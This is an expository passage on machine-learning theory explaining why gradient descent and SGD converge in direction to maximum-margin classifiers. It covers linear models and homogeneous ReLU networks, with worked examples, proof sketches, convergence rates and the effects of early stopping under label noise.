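The vector ŵ is the solution of the support vector machine, a classical method that maximizes the margin directly. Dividing a vector of length 1 with margin γ by γ gives a vector of length 1/γ that satisfies w·z ≥ 1 on every example, so the shortest such vector comes from the largest margin, and the maximum margin is 1/‖ŵ‖. Gradient descent therefore has an implicit bias toward the support vector machine's solution.

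The predictor in the theorem has no constant term. One can add a constant b by giving every input an extra coordinate equal to 1, and the theorem still holds, but b then counts toward the length of the weight vector. The standard support vector machine does not count b, so the two classifiers generally differ. Soudry and colleagues proved the corresponding result for more than two classes with the usual cross-entropy loss, for almost every separable training set.

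### Why the weights turn toward the maximum margin

The argument is easiest to follow for the exponential loss, e^(−w·z), summed over the examples.

**The weights must grow.** Let u be a vector that separates the training set. Each example pushes w in the direction of its own z, with strength e^(−w·z). Since u·z > 0 for every example, every push has a positive component along u, so the pushes can't cancel and the gradient is not zero at any finite w. But gradient descent with a small enough step on a smooth loss drives the gradient to zero, which can happen here only if every w·z goes to infinity. The weights therefore grow without bound, and the predictor eventually classifies every training example correctly.

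If the direction of w settles, growing weights concentrate the gradient on the examples with the smallest margins, as with the logistic loss. When the weights have length 10, an example with a normalized output of 0.6 has 37% of the influence on the gradient of one at 0.5. At length 100, it has only 0.005%. Eventually only the examples with the smallest margin, the support vectors, matter.

**The weights become a positive combination of those examples.** The weight vector is its starting value plus the sum of all the pushes. Because the weights grow without bound, the starting value and the early pushes become negligible. If we rescale the limiting direction so that the smallest w·z equals 1, we get

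ŵ = sum of α·z over the training examples, where every α ≥ 0 and α = 0 for any example with ŵ·z > 1

**Only the maximum-margin direction has this form.** These are the KKT conditions of the support vector machine. Let v be any other vector with v·z ≥ 1 on every example. Then v·ŵ is the sum of α(v·z), which is at least the sum of the α's. That sum equals ‖ŵ‖², so v·ŵ ≥ ‖ŵ‖² and v must be longer than ŵ. This calculation relies on the output being linear in the weights, and it is the part of the proof that fails for networks.

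The logarithm comes from matching growth rates. If w = ŵ·ln t, a support vector's coefficient in the gradient is e^(−ln t) = 1/t, and ln t also grows by about 1/t per step. An example with ŵ·z = 1.5 has coefficient t^(−1.5), which has a finite sum over time, so its total contribution is part of the bounded remainder.

This sketch assumed that the direction converges, which a proof must establish. Soudry and colleagues substitute w(t) = ŵ·ln t + ρ(t) into the update rule and show that, outside degenerate cases, ρ changes by at most a constant times t^(−ν) at step t, with ν > 1, so the changes have a finite sum.

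Reaching the maximum margin depends on the exponential tail of the loss. If the slope of the loss fell like a power of w·z, say 1/(w·z)³, the example at 0.6 would keep 58% of the influence of the example at 0.5 however large the weights grew. Later work that Soudry and colleagues cite shows that losses with such tails do not lead to the maximum margin.

### An example with exact solutions

Two training examples with label +1 lie at (1, 0) and (0, 2). Under the exponential loss, gradient flow from zero obeys

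dw₁/dt = e^(−w₁) and dw₂/dt = 2e^(−2w₂)

and the solutions are

w₁ = ln(1 + t) and w₂ = ½ ln(1 + 4t)

The outputs on the two examples are w₁ and 2w₂. The margin is largest when the outputs are equal, so the best direction is (2, 1)/√5, with a margin of 2/√5 ≈ 0.894. The first example always has the smaller output, so the normalized margin at time t is w₁/‖w‖.

| Time t | w₁ | w₂ | Loss | Normalized margin | Share of maximum | Angle from best direction |
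|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| just after 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0.447 | 50% | 37° |
| 1 | 0.693 | 0.805 | 0.70 | 0.653 | 73% | 23° |
| 100 | 4.615 | 2.997 | 0.012 | 0.839 | 94% | 6.4° |
| 1,000,000 | 13.816 | 7.601 | 0.00000125 | 0.876 | 98% | 2.3° |
| 1.4 trillion | 27.97 | 14.68 | about 10^(−12) | 0.885 | 99% | 1.1° |

At the start, each example contributes to the update in proportion to its length, so the weights first move in the direction (1, 2). But the first coordinate needs the larger weight, because (1, 0) is closer to the origin than (0, 2). The flow corrects this as the output on (0, 2) grows faster than the output on (1, 0), which reduces the contribution of (0, 2) to the update.

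The solutions match the theorem's formula. Here ŵ = (1, ½), which is the first example plus ¼ of the second. For large t, w₁ is about ln t and w₂ is about ½ ln t + ln 2. The remainder w − ŵ ln t therefore tends to (0, ln 2) ≈ (0, 0.693), while ŵ ln t keeps growing. This fixed offset causes the entire margin gap, which is about 0.277/ln t as a fraction of the maximum margin.

The effect of a bad starting point also fades, but slowly. If the flow starts at (0, 5), then w₁ evolves exactly as it does from zero, and w₂ = ½ ln(e¹⁰ + 4t). At t = 100 the margin is only 76% of the maximum, compared with 94% when the flow starts from zero. By t = 1,000,000 both runs have reached 98%.

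### Why the noise in SGD dies out

SGD with a fixed step size usually does not settle. If no predictor fits all the examples, the individual examples' gradients cancel out at the weights with the lowest average loss, but they are not all zero, so the next random batch pushes the weights away. The standard remedy is to shrink the step size over time or average the weights.

On separable data this problem does not arise, as Nacson, Srebro and Soudry (2018), in *Stochastic Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, proved. Let v list the strengths with which the examples push, one positive number per example, and let u be the unit vector with the maximum margin γ. Every z has a component of at least γ along u, so the full gradient, the sum over all examples, has length at least γ times the sum of the strengths, which is at least γ‖v‖. The gradient of any batch, summed over its examples, has length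 at most σ‖v‖. Hence

length of any batch gradient ≤ (σ/γ) × length of the full gradient

So when the full gradient goes to zero, every possible batch gradient does too, and the noise in the updates vanishes. The inequality also lets the analysis of SGD follow the one for gradient descent. Nacson and colleagues showed that the loss converges to zero, that SGD eventually classifies every example correctly, and that the squared lengths of all the steps have a finite sum.

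For losses with an exponential tail and almost every separable training set, they then proved that

w(t) = ŵ · ln(ηt/N) + ρ(t)

where η is the step size, N is the number of training examples and ρ stays bounded. The limit is the same maximum-margin direction that gradient descent reaches, at the same rate. Random sampling makes the path differ from that of gradient descent by a bounded amount, and a bounded amount does not matter when ŵ·ln t goes to infinity.

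In the worked example, suppose that SGD uses one random example per step and a step size of 1, so each step changes either w₁ or w₂. After 10,000 steps, SGD has drawn the first example about 5,000 times, typically give or take 50, and w₁ is about ln 5,000 ≈ 8.5. Drawing it 5,050 times instead would raise w₁ by only 0.01, because w₁ grows with the logarithm of the number of draws.

If SGD draws each batch independently, the theorem requires a step size below 2γ²B/(βσ²), where B is the batch size. If SGD passes through the whole training set in each epoch, as practitioners usually do, the permitted step is smaller by roughly a factor of the number of batches per epoch. The limit is stricter because the proof covers every order of the batches, even the worst one.

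### What the rate means for real training

Soudry and colleagues showed that under gradient descent the loss falls like 1/t, while the gap to the maximum margin and the distance between the current direction and the best one both fall like 1/ln t. Nacson and colleagues obtained the same rates for SGD on almost every separable training set. The rates are essentially tight, because Soudry and colleagues give an example that attains them.

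In the worked example, going from 94% to 98% of the maximum margin takes ten thousand times as long as everything before it. Going from 98% to 99% multiplies the time by another 1.4 million, and reaching 99.9% would take a time of about 10^120. This slow convergence is a problem for any proof that needs a near-maximum margin, as in the linear problem of Glasgow and colleagues.

The margin keeps improving after the training loss has become tiny, which is what first interested people who train networks. In 2017, Soudry and colleagues trained a convolutional network on CIFAR10 with SGD and momentum for 4,000 epochs. Between epochs 400 and 4,000, the training loss fell from 0.002 to 0.00003 and the validation error from 9.1% to 8.9%, while the validation loss rose from 0.77 to 1.18. The linear theorem predicts such a rise whenever the limiting predictor gets at least one validation example wrong,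 because the growing weights make the wrong output larger and the loss on that example grows like ln t. Soudry and colleagues concluded that the decision to stop training should be based on validation error rather than validation loss. The theorem does not cover their network, so the experiment illustrates the linear theory but does not test it.

Much of the slowness comes from small, fixed steps. The loss flattens as it falls. For inputs of length at most 1, the length of the gradient and the curvature are both at most the loss itself, so a step that would be too large early on is safe later. In *Exponential Convergence of (Stochastic) Gradient Descent for Separable Logistic Regression*, Kale, Marion and colleagues (2026) use this to prove that a schedule of growing steps, set in advance from γ and the starting point, makes the loss fall almost exponentially in the number of steps without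 ever rising. For SGD, they set each step from the loss on the current batch and again get exponential convergence.

Large constant steps also work, after a period of instability. The limit theorem itself survives. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025), in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, state it for gradient descent with any fixed step size, provided that the training inputs are linearly independent. But the loss can go up and down for a while first. Wen, Wen and Teng (2026), in *Tight Transition Time Bounds for Separable Logistic Regression*, settled how long this can last. For n examples in d dimensions, a fixed and sufficiently small margin, and a large step size η, the worst case is of order

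(ln η)^k, where k is the smaller of n − 2 and d − 2

With two examples or two dimensions, the delay does not depend on η. Crawshaw and Liu conjectured in 2026 that this was true in every dimension, but the new theorem refutes the conjecture. In the simulations with three examples in three dimensions, the loss kept oscillating even after the predictor had classified every example correctly, because two examples alternately dominated the updates. Since the delay grows so slowly with η, one can choose a very large step size. If the number of steps T is known beforehand, gradient descent can reach a loss of order e^(−aT^(1/k))/T, for some constant a > 0.

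These results concern the loss. For the margin, *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026) reports theorems showing that normalized gradient descent, which divides the gradient by its size, shrinks the margin gap at a rate of 1/t instead of 1/ln t.

### A good margin long before the best one

With γ = 0.01, the 1/ln t rate alone guarantees a positive margin on every example only after about e^100 ≈ 10^43 steps, ignoring constants. The theorem would be almost useless if test error depended on reaching the maximum margin, but *Gradient Methods Never Overfit On Separable Data* (Shamir, 2020) showed that the predictor generalizes well much earlier.

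The setting is one in which some predictor separates the whole data distribution with margin γ, not only the training set, and no input is longer than 1. With m training examples and T steps, the test error is, with high probability, at most

1/(γ²T) + 1/(γ²m), up to constants and logarithmic factors

While T is below m, the first term dominates, and the bound on the test error falls at the same rate as the training loss guarantee. Once T passes m, the bound stays at about 1/(γ²m) however long training continues. Up to logarithmic factors, no learning algorithm can guarantee a lower test error in this setting.

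The proof never looks at the limit. For gradient flow from zero with the exponential loss it runs as follows:

1. Convexity implies that the weights never move away from a vector v whose loss is lower than the current loss. They start at distance ‖v‖ from it, so their length is at most 2‖v‖.
2. Suppose that the current average loss is ε. The maximum-margin direction, scaled to length ln(1/ε)/γ, has a loss of at most ε. Taking this vector as v, the weights have length at most 2 ln(1/ε)/γ.
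3. An average loss of ε means that at most a share p of the examples can have a loss of ε/p or more. All the others have label × output above ln(p/ε).
4. Dividing by the length of the weights, all but a share p of the examples have a normalized margin above (γ/2) · ln(p/ε)/ln(1/ε).

The loss at time T is at most 1/(γ²T). If γ²T = 10,000, then with p = 1% the ratio of logarithms is at least one half, and at least 99% of the examples have a margin above γ/4. This argument can never give more than γ/2, so it doesn't show convergence to the maximum margin. But in a margin bound with a penalty of the form 1/(γ²m), the penalty grows only 16-fold when the margin is a quarter as large, and the bound allows a small share of examples to fall short. Shamir also proved that after T steps, the share of examples without a guaranteed positive margin can't be much smaller than 1/(γ²T).

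The result for SGD is slightly weaker. It bounds the expected test error of the average of all the weight vectors that SGD has visited, for the logistic loss with one example per batch and a step size of 1.

The logarithmic factors are large in practice. When T is close to m, the proof establishes a margin of only γ/(4 ln(γ²m)) on nearly all examples, which multiplies the second term by 16 ln²(γ²m). With γ²m = 100, that factor is about 340 and the bound is vacuous. With γ²m = 10,000, the second term is about 14%, before any further constants. The theorem also gives no useful bound where the maximum margin is small for the sample size, as in the numerical version of Glasgow and colleagues' problem, where γ²m is about 1.25 for every m after rescaling the inputs to length 1.

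*Non-asymptotic implicit bias of logistic regression at early-stage gradient descent dynamics* (Bao, 2026) follows the angle between the weight vector and the maximum-margin direction early in training. In simulations, this angle shrinks quickly while the weight vector is still short. The same happens in the worked example, where the cosine of the angle is 0.80 at the start, 0.92 at t = 1 and 0.994 at t = 100. The 1/ln t analysis holds only for large t, so it can't describe this phase.

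Bao's theorem covers gradient flow and small-step gradient descent on the exponential loss, and extends to the logistic loss for gradient flow. It shows that 1 minus the cosine falls at least as fast as a constant minus a multiple of ln ln t, until the cosine reaches a threshold that depends on the data. A lower bound of the same form shows that this dependence on t is tight. The threshold is about γ in general, and about √γ when the average example lies almost exactly along the maximum-margin direction. For γ = 0.1, the two thresholds are about 0.1 and 0.32.

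Gradient descent from zero has a cosine of at least γ with the best direction from its first step, because it adds up examples of length at most 1 that each have a component of at least γ along that direction. A margin theorem needs a much larger cosine. When γ = 0.1, the cosine alone would have to exceed about 0.995 to guarantee even a positive margin on every example.

The constants are also a problem. The coefficient of ln ln t in Bao's upper bound is at most γ³/2, which is 0.0005 for γ = 0.1. With that coefficient, the theorem allows so many steps for raising the cosine by 0.1 that the count has more than 10^80 digits. It therefore gives a mathematical form for the early phase but does not explain the speed in the simulations. Bao lists a better threshold as an open question and expects it to need extra assumptions about the data or a probabilistic argument, because the present proof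 uses only the geometry of the training set.

### When the limit is worse than stopping early

Shamir's setting has no noise, meaning that some predictor is right on every possible input. With noisy labels, the maximum-margin limit can be a bad predictor. When the inputs have at least as many dimensions as there are training examples, the training set is usually separable whatever its labels are, so gradient descent eventually fits the wrong labels too.

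Wu and colleagues compared the limit with gradient descent that stops at a well-chosen time. In their model the inputs are Gaussian, and a logistic formula with a true weight vector w* gives the probability of each label. Even w* makes a constant share of errors on new inputs, but the number of dimensions is large enough for the training set to be separable. They proved the following:

- With a suitable stopping time, the predictor's test loss approaches the best possible value as the number of examples grows. Its error rate and its predicted probabilities also approach the best possible ones.
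- Without stopping, the test loss goes to infinity and the predicted probabilities stay wrong by a constant amount.
- In a class of problems where the number of dimensions is about n ln n for n examples, every linear predictor that fits the training set has an error rate that exceeds the best possible one by at least a constant times 1/√(ln n).

The last bound applies to every predictor that separates the training data, so finding one with a larger margin can't help. Bringing 1/√(ln n) down to 0.1 would take e^100 examples, whereas a polynomial number is enough for gradient descent with early stopping. The result also qualifies the advice to ignore a rising validation loss, because with noisy labels the rise can accompany useless probabilities and a worsening error rate.

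Buna, Liu and Rebeschini (2026), in *Minimax Optimal Early-Stopped Gradient Descent for Gaussian Mixture Classification*, obtained a sharper comparison for a different model, in which the two classes are Gaussians centred at μ and −μ and each label is flipped with probability p below one half. They proved that gradient descent with early stopping learns at the best rate any method can achieve, for many ways of spreading the input variance across dimensions. If the i-th largest variance falls like 1/i², the excess error shrinks like n^(−2/3). Every predictor that fits the training set, including the maximum-margin one, has an excess error of at least a constant times 1/ln n when the dimension is about n ln n. Going from a thousand to a million examples divides n^(−2/3) by 100 and 1/ln n by 2.

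They also ran the experiment, with 972 examples in 3,888 dimensions and 10% flipped labels. The excess test error fell, then rose as gradient descent approached a perfect fit.

Both papers choose the stopping time using quantities that a practitioner doesn't know. Buna and colleagues, for example, stop when the weight vector becomes four times as long as the best one, Σ⁻¹μ, where Σ is the covariance matrix of the clouds. Their theorem shows that a good stopping time exists but doesn't give a way to find it. The lower bound for predictors that fit the data is also specific to cases where d is moderately larger than n. It is of order n/d, so it becomes small when d is much larger than n ln n, and Wu and colleagues cite several settings in which the maximum-margin predictor does well despite label noise. They conjecture that in other cases, especially when the variances fall off quickly, this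 predictor's excess error does not shrink.

Stopping early has a similar effect to penalizing large weights. Wu and colleagues compared the result of t steps of gradient descent from zero, with a sufficiently small step size η, to the minimizer of the loss plus (λ/2)‖w‖², where λ = 1/(ηt). For every smooth convex loss, the angle between the two weight vectors is at most 45 degrees, and the length of one is between 0.585 and 3.415 times the length of the other. On separable data, both vectors approach the maximum-margin direction as t grows and λ shrinks. With noisy labels, the useful predictors come earlier, while some training examples still have negative margins. A theorem about SGD on such data would have to control the margins of most examples at a finite time, as Shamir's does, instead of the smallest margin in the limit.

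## Proving that a network's weights settle into a stationary direction

The linear proof works because each training example always pushes the weights in the same direction. In a neural network, that direction depends on the current weights, so it changes during training. The proofs for networks rely on homogeneity instead. They show that gradient flow converges to a single stationary direction, and that SGD on ReLU networks approaches the set of stationary directions. The SGD result assumes that the normalized margin stays positive, which nobody has proved for networks in general.

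### Homogeneous networks and the margin problem

In symbols, homogeneity means that f(cθ; x) = c^L · f(θ; x) for every c > 0, where f is the network's output and θ its weights. Consider two hidden ReLU units:

f(x) = a₁·max(0, w₁·x) + a₂·max(0, w₂·x)

with a₁ = 2, w₁ = (1, 1), a₂ = −1 and w₂ = (1, −1). On the input (2, 1) the hidden units compute 3 and 1, so the output is 6 − 1 = 5. If all six weights double, the hidden units compute 6 and 2, the outer weights are 4 and −2, and the output is 20, which is 2² × 5. So L = 2. The weight vector has length 3, and the normalized output is 5/9.

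Doubling every weight would only double a constant added to the final output, while the rest of the output would grow by more, so the constant breaks homogeneity. But if training changes only the hidden layer and leaves the outer weights fixed, the output is homogeneous of degree 1 in the trained weights, even with the constant. Some of the small networks discussed below are trained this way.

Homogeneity ties the gradient to the weights. Differentiating f(cθ) = c^L f(θ) with respect to c and setting c = 1 gives Euler's identity:

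θ·∇f(θ) = L · f(θ)

In the example, the gradient is 3 and 1 for the outer weights, (4, 2) for w₁ and (−2, −1) for w₂. Its inner product with the weights is 6 − 1 + 6 − 1 = 10, which is 2 × 5.

Let qᵢ stand for label × output on example i. Finding the maximum margin is the same as finding the smallest weights that give every example a margin of at least 1:

minimize ½‖θ‖² subject to qᵢ(θ) ≥ 1 for every i

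Along a direction with normalized margin γ, the weights meet the constraints once their length reaches γ^(−1/L), so the shortest solution has the largest normalized margin. The KKT conditions for this problem are:

- Every example has qᵢ ≥ 1.
- The weights are a combination of the examples' gradients, θ = sum of λᵢ∇qᵢ(θ), with no negative λᵢ.
- λᵢ = 0 for every example with qᵢ > 1.

Together, the hardest examples push the weights exactly in the direction they already point, so the weights grow without turning. A ReLU has no derivative where its input is exactly zero, so the conditions allow any value between the slopes on the two sides.

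For a linear predictor, ∇qᵢ is a fixed vector, but for a network it depends on θ. *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks* shows that a stationary direction is the maximum-margin solution of a linear problem whose features are the network's gradients at that direction. Because these features change with the direction, a network can have many stationary directions, including some with poor margins.

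### Why the margin cannot fall under gradient flow

Lyu and Li work with a smoothed version of the normalized margin. For the exponential loss summed over N examples, ℓ = sum of e^(−qᵢ), it is

M = log(1/ℓ) / ‖θ‖^L

Since ℓ lies between e^(−q) and N·e^(−q), where q is the smallest qᵢ, M falls short of the normalized margin by at most log N / ‖θ‖^L. This gap tends to zero as the weights grow.

The theorem starts at a time when ℓ < 1. Every e^(−qᵢ) is then below 1, so the network classifies every example correctly. The condition is stricter than separation, because 50,000 correctly classified examples that all have qᵢ = 1 give an ℓ of about 18,400. The condition holds whenever the smallest qᵢ is above log N, which is about 10.8 for N = 50,000.

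From that time on, M never decreases under gradient flow. The proof starts from the rate of change of θ, which is θ′ = −∇ℓ = sum of e^(−qᵢ)∇qᵢ.

1. The loss falls at the rate ℓ′ = ∇ℓ·θ′ = −‖θ′‖².
2. By Euler's identity, θ·θ′ = sum of e^(−qᵢ) θ·∇qᵢ = L × sum of e^(−qᵢ)qᵢ.
3. No single term exceeds the sum, so e^(−qᵢ) ≤ ℓ and qᵢ ≥ log(1/ℓ) for every example. Putting this into line 2 gives θ·θ′ ≥ L·ℓ·log(1/ℓ), which is positive because ℓ < 1. The weights therefore keep growing.
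4. The Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, θ·θ′ ≤ ‖θ‖‖θ′‖, gives ‖θ′‖² ≥ (θ·θ′)² / ‖θ‖².
5. Since log M = log log(1/ℓ) − L·log‖θ‖, its rate of change is ‖θ′‖² / (ℓ·log(1/ℓ)) − L(θ·θ′)/‖θ‖².
6. By line 3, the first term in line 5 is at least L‖θ′‖²/(θ·θ′). By line 4, that is at least L(θ·θ′)/‖θ‖², which is exactly the term subtracted. So log M cannot decrease.

Cauchy-Schwarz is an equality only when θ′ is parallel to θ, so M strictly increases whenever the weights change direction. The normalized margin can decrease temporarily, but it stays above M, and the gap between them shrinks to zero. With a modified M, the result also holds for more than two classes, and for the logistic loss once the summed loss is below ln 2.

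### From a rising margin to a single direction

The slack in line 4 measures how fast the weights turn. Let u = θ/‖θ‖ be the direction, and measure time by r = log‖θ‖. Then

d(log M)/dr ≥ L · ‖du/dr‖²

M can't exceed the maximum margin, so the integral of ‖du/dr‖² over all of training is finite. The direction must therefore barely turn at some arbitrarily late times, which means the gradient points almost exactly along the weights. At those times the KKT conditions nearly hold, with λᵢ proportional to e^(−qᵢ), and the examples with larger margins have almost no influence. Lyu and Li use this argument to prove that every limit point of the direction is a stationary direction.

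A limit point is a direction that the weights keep returning to, though they may move away in between. The direction could therefore keep moving. If it turned at speed 1/r, the integral of its squared speed from r = 1 would be 1, but it would travel an infinite distance. Lyu and Li use a surface shaped like a Mexican hat to build a smooth homogeneous function on which the gradient flow circles forever.

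*Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning* (Ji and Telgarsky, 2020) ruled this out for ordinary networks. It proved that the path of u has finite length, so the weights converge to one direction and each example's normalized output converges too. The proof's assumptions are nearly those of Lyu and Li, plus a condition called definability, which excludes functions that oscillate infinitely often. ReLU, convolution and max-pooling layers meet this condition, as do the exponential and logistic losses.

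The proof bounds the length of the remaining path by a function of the remaining increase in the margin. For example, if the margin near its limit looks like a − x², where x is the remaining distance, then the margin has x² left to gain, and the remaining distance is the square root of that amount. Some such relation always exists for definable functions, although it need not be a square root. Earlier theorems of this type did not cover the combination of ReLU layers, the exponential function and weights that go to infinity, so Ji and Telgarsky had to rebuild much of the theory.

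If the network's gradients also change continuously at a bounded rate (which a squared ReLU allows and the plain ReLU does not), "Directional convergence and alignment in deep learning" proves that the gradient and the weights converge to the same direction. For deep linear networks, it follows that the product of the layers converges in direction to the maximum-margin linear predictor. For two-layer squared-ReLU networks with fixed outer signs, the paper proves a margin within 4ε of the best that an infinitely wide network could reach. This result requires a time at which every hidden unit is within ε of its own final direction and the hidden units of each sign come within ε of every possible direction. The number of hidden units needed to meet this condition grows exponentially with the input dimension.

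### What breaks for SGD on ReLU networks

The argument above uses ℓ′ = −‖θ′‖², which means that the loss falls at every moment. In gradient descent, a smooth loss still falls at each step if the step size is small relative to the inverse of the curvature. Lyu and Li use this to extend their theorem to gradient descent on smooth homogeneous networks, such as those with the ReLU raised to a power above 2. The step size can be a small constant or grow almost as fast as 1/ℓ as the loss falls.

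A gradient step is not guaranteed to decrease the function near a kink. For example, gradient descent on |x| with a step size of 0.1 moves from x = 0.01 to x = −0.09, where the function is nine times as high. With a smaller step size, the function can still increase, but only from points closer to the kink. Lyu and Li leave ReLU networks out of their theorem for gradient descent because they know of no inequality that guarantees a decrease in the non-smooth case.

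Kinks matter partly because the final direction often lies exactly on one. In *On the Rate of Convergence of GD in Non-linear Neural Networks*, Smorodinsky, Gimpelson and Safran (2026) study a network with two hidden units trained on the inputs −1 and +1. In the limit, each unit's kink sits exactly on the training input that the other unit classifies. In *A Minimal ReLU Classifier on Non-Linearly Separable Data*, Nguyen, Yadav and colleagues (2026) trained a network with 16 hidden units to tell handwritten 3s from 5s, and some images were still switching hidden units on and off late in training.

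SGD adds noise, and a batch that leaves out the hardest example can turn the weights in a direction that lowers that example's margin. In the linear case, one vector with a positive component along every example kept the noise in proportion to the full gradient. In a homogeneous network, the weight vector can serve as that vector, since by Euler's identity each ∇qᵢ has a component of L·qᵢ/‖θ‖ along it. But this component is large enough for this only while the normalized margin stays above a fixed positive number.

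### SGD as a noisy ascent on the margin

Schechtman and Schreuder handle finite steps, kinks and noise together. They analyse SGD with a constant step size and random batches of a fixed size, on the exponential or logistic loss averaged over the training set. The network must be homogeneous and built from pieces described by polynomials, as ReLU networks without bias terms are. At a kink, the theorem allows the value that backpropagation returns, which may not be a valid subgradient of the whole network because software picks a slope for the ReLU at zero and applies the chain rule as usual.

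Lyu and Li's proof follows a smoothed margin that rises. Schechtman and Schreuder follow the direction itself. Let w be the weights at step k, u = w/‖w‖, and η the step size. Dividing the SGD update by ‖w‖ gives an update for u:

new u = u + s·(g + noise) + an error of order s²

Here g is a weighted average of the examples' gradients at u, without its component along u. The weights in the average are proportional to the slopes of the loss, so as ‖w‖ grows the examples with the smallest margin dominate, and g approaches an upward slope of the normalized margin. The noise averages to zero given everything that has happened so far, and its size stays below a fixed constant. So the direction climbs the margin, in noisy steps of size

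s = η · ‖w‖^(L−2) · (average size of the loss slope over the training set)

This effective step shrinks even when the step size η is constant. For a two-layer network with the exponential loss, it equals η times the average loss. With η = 0.1 and an average loss of 0.001, the direction moves as if the step size were 0.0001.

How fast s shrinks depends on how fast the weights grow. Once the normalized margin stays above some ε > 0, the slopes of the loss are at most about e^(−ε‖w‖^L), so each step adds to ‖w‖^L an amount that is exponentially small in ‖w‖^L. A quantity m that grows by e^(−am) per step reaches about (log k)/a after k steps, and ‖w‖^L similarly ends up between two constant multiples of log k. The loss and s then fall at least as fast as some negative power of k.

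The effective steps shrink to zero, but their sum is infinite because ‖w‖ goes to infinity while growing by a factor of at most e^(Cs) per step, for some constant C. Stochastic approximation, the theory of noisy recursions, requires both properties. The shrinking steps let the noise average out, and the infinite sum keeps the process from stalling before it reaches a point where the slope is zero. Over long stretches, the path of u therefore follows a continuous ascent on the margin. The theorem shows that, with probability 1, the normalized margin converges to a positive number and the distance from u to the set of stationary directions goes to zero.

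With ordinary subgradients, these are exactly the stationary directions of Lyu and Li. The theorem does not show that u settles on one of them. If the stationary directions form a continuous ridge of equal margin, u could drift along it forever. Ji and Telgarsky's result rules out such drift for gradient flow. The theorem also places no limit on the step size, although SGD on non-smooth functions normally requires the user to shrink the steps.

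The update for u also shows why u approaches its limit so slowly. Each step raises log‖w‖ by about s·L·γ, where γ is the current normalized margin. Since ‖w‖^L grows like log k, the effective steps through step k sum to roughly (log log k)/(L²γ). Going from a thousand steps to a million adds about 0.69/(L²γ) to this sum, and so does going from a million to a trillion.

### The assumption that the margin stays positive

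All of this depends on Schechtman and Schreuder's Assumption 3, that with probability 1 there is some ε > 0 such that the normalized margin stays above ε from some step onwards. The proofs that the weights grow like log k and that s shrinks both use this ε. Under this assumption, SGD eventually separates the data and keeps it separated, and the normalized margin doesn't approach zero.

Earlier theorems on gradient flow needed much less: the loss only had to be low enough at one moment, because M cannot fall afterwards. For SGD on a ReLU network, no quantity is known to rise at every step, so a low loss at one step does not guarantee a low loss at the next. Schechtman and Schreuder regard Assumption 3 as a stability assumption and note that stability is notoriously hard to prove for stochastic, non-smooth methods.

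Part of the difficulty is that a positive margin is needed to show that the effective steps shrink, and shrinking steps are needed to show that the margin stays positive. One way around this circularity would be to start when the margin is 2ε and the loss is already tiny, and follow SGD until the margin first falls below ε. All the estimates hold up to that point, so it would be enough to show that the margin rarely falls that far. In a smooth network, each step changes the qᵢ by a predictable amount plus an error of order s², and these errors can have a small total. At a kink, the error can be of order s, and the sum of s over all steps is infinite. A proof would have to show that the errors at kinks mostly cancel or push the margin upwards.

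Schechtman and Schreuder also prove a version with a weaker assumption about the margin. For the exponential loss, this version adds the assumption that the weights go to infinity, but the normalized margin only has to stay above log(‖w‖^(L−1))/‖w‖^L eventually. For L = 2, this threshold is 0.023 at ‖w‖ = 10 and 0.0005 at ‖w‖ = 100, so the margin may tend to zero. If it does, the limit points need not correspond to KKT points. This version also requires a decreasing step size when training with random batches.

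Other recent theorems make similar assumptions. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (2026) assumes that the direction converges and that its margin is positive. *The Implicit Bias of Steepest Descent with Mini-batch Stochastic Gradient* (2026) shows how batch noise can prevent separation. It studies methods that rescale each update to a fixed size. Without momentum, its guarantee requires

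γ > 4(n/b − 1)R

for n examples in batches of b, where γ is the margin and R bounds the size of the data. A margin can't exceed R, so the condition fails as soon as there are two batches. The paper states that the restriction is not just a product of loose estimates. Plain SGD takes tiny steps on batches that it already classifies well, but with fixed-size updates a batch of easy examples pushes as hard as a batch of misclassified ones.

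For a network small enough to analyse completely, Nguyen and colleagues proved that training stays where it should. The inputs are −1, 0 and 1 with labels +1, −1 and +1, which no linear predictor can separate. The network is

f(x) = max(0, wx + b) + max(0, −wx + b) + g

and the method is gradient descent on all three examples, so there are kinks and finite steps but no noise. Every set of weights that classifies all three examples correctly has |w| > |b|. Inside this region the problem is logistic regression on a data set that changes whenever b changes sign. Gradient descent can leave the region only through b ≤ −|w|. There both hidden units are off for all three inputs, the gradient for w and b is zero, and the loss can never again fall below log(27/4) ≈ 1.91.

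The weights provably stay in the good region if the step size is at most |w|/2, or if it is at most 1 and 2g < |w| + b. If they stay there, (|w|, b, g) converges in direction to (2, 0, −1)/√5, which has the maximum margin. The proof works because w and b can only move in certain ways. If the two hidden units have separate input weights, w₁ and w₂, even gradient flow can leave the good region. The theorem covers only starting points that are already well aligned with the maximum-margin direction.

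A general proof can't rely on a falling loss either. Nguyen and colleagues show that, from some starting points, an arbitrarily large step size η raises the loss to a multiple of η in one step and makes it exponentially small in the next, without the weights leaving the good region. For w = 0.2, b = 0.1, g = −0.1 and η = 64, their limiting formulas give a loss of about 24 after one step and about 0.0003 after two.

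Training runs often fail in narrow networks. In the experiment on handwritten 3s and 5s, 23 of 30 runs fitted the data and kept fitting it, while the other seven ended with every hidden unit off. Smorodinsky and colleagues found that 2,368 of 10,000 random starts led to a small loss in a network with two hidden units. Lyu and Li cite proofs that gradient descent fits the training data when the network is wide enough. These proofs make the first part of Assumption 3 more plausible for wide networks, but they don't show that SGD keeps the margin positive forever.

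### How fast the weights and the margin converge

For gradient flow on a homogeneous network, and for gradient descent on a smooth one, Lyu and Li proved that the loss and the length of the weights follow these rates up to constant factors:

loss ~ 1 / (t · (log t)^(2−2/L)) and ‖θ‖ ~ (log t)^(1/L)

For gradient descent, t is the sum of the step sizes. With L = 1 these are the linear rates, 1/t and log t.

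The exponent comes from the same quantities as the proof that M rises. Late in training the gradient is nearly parallel to the weights, so its length is about L·ℓ·log(1/ℓ)/‖θ‖, and ‖θ‖ is proportional to (log(1/ℓ))^(1/L). The loss falls at a rate equal to the square of the gradient's length, so this rate is proportional to ℓ²·(log(1/ℓ))^(2−2/L). Solving for ℓ gives the formula. Deeper networks reduce the loss slightly faster while their weights grow more slowly. For L = 5, the weights lengthen by only 15% between t = 1,000 and t = 1,000,000.

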